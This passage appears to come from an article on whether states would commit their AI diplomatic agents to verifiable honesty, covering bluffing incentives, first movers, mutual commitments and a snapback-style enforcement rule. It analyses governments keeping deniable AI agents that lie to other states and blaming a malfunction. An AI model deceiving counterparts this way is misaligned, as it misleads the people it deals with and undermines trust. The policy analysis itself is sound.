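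Political leaders also have shorter horizons than states. A foreign minister who expects to leave office in a year gets all of the immediate gain from a lie but bears little of the later loss. If an ordinary AI agent lies, the minister can blame a malfunction, but a verified agent removes that excuse. And because no government can foresee every crisis, even one that never expects to lie may want to keep the option, as it might keep weapons it hopes not to use.

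These arguments are strongest for covert operations and for states hiding their weakness. They are weaker for ordinary bargaining, where a lie is useful only if the other side believes it. If every ministry sends a deniable agent, other states will learn to ignore them all. States may therefore send honest agents when they need to be believed and deniable ones otherwise.

### Who would go first

An honest agent would most benefit states that others distrust but that rarely need to bluff, such as a government that has just replaced one with a record of lying. A trusted state has little reason to pay for inspections and reveal its secrets for a gain of .004 per dispute. The first states to ask for inspection may therefore be those whose commitments the others are least likely to believe.

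In the model, the downstream state gains by binding itself to honesty even if its upstream neighbour doesn't, because its warnings then deter more challengers. Most of the benefit goes to the neighbour, though, so each state would gain more if both were bound. If the two states took turns as challenger and defender, each would gain about .004 from its own honesty and .018 from its neighbour's over every two disputes. A downstream government could therefore offer its commitment in exchange for the upstream state's.

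A rival might still refuse. A state with good spies gains less from its neighbour's honesty because it can already catch many of the neighbour's lies. A state with more to hide has more to lose from inspection, and a secretly weak state gains far more from bluffing than from other states' honesty. Patell and Guest leave open how restraint could work between several countries, but suggest that an agreement might allow stronger mechanisms than one state could use alone.

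One possible model is the snapback in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party complained of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A mutual honesty rule could release both states from their commitments after an unresolved complaint. The rule would need a limit on false complaints, since a state that wanted to bluff could accuse the other of lying to escape it.

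The two river governments would find it easiest to begin with reservoir levels, which a sealed gauge can confirm. Neither would lose or gain much by being unable to lie about them.
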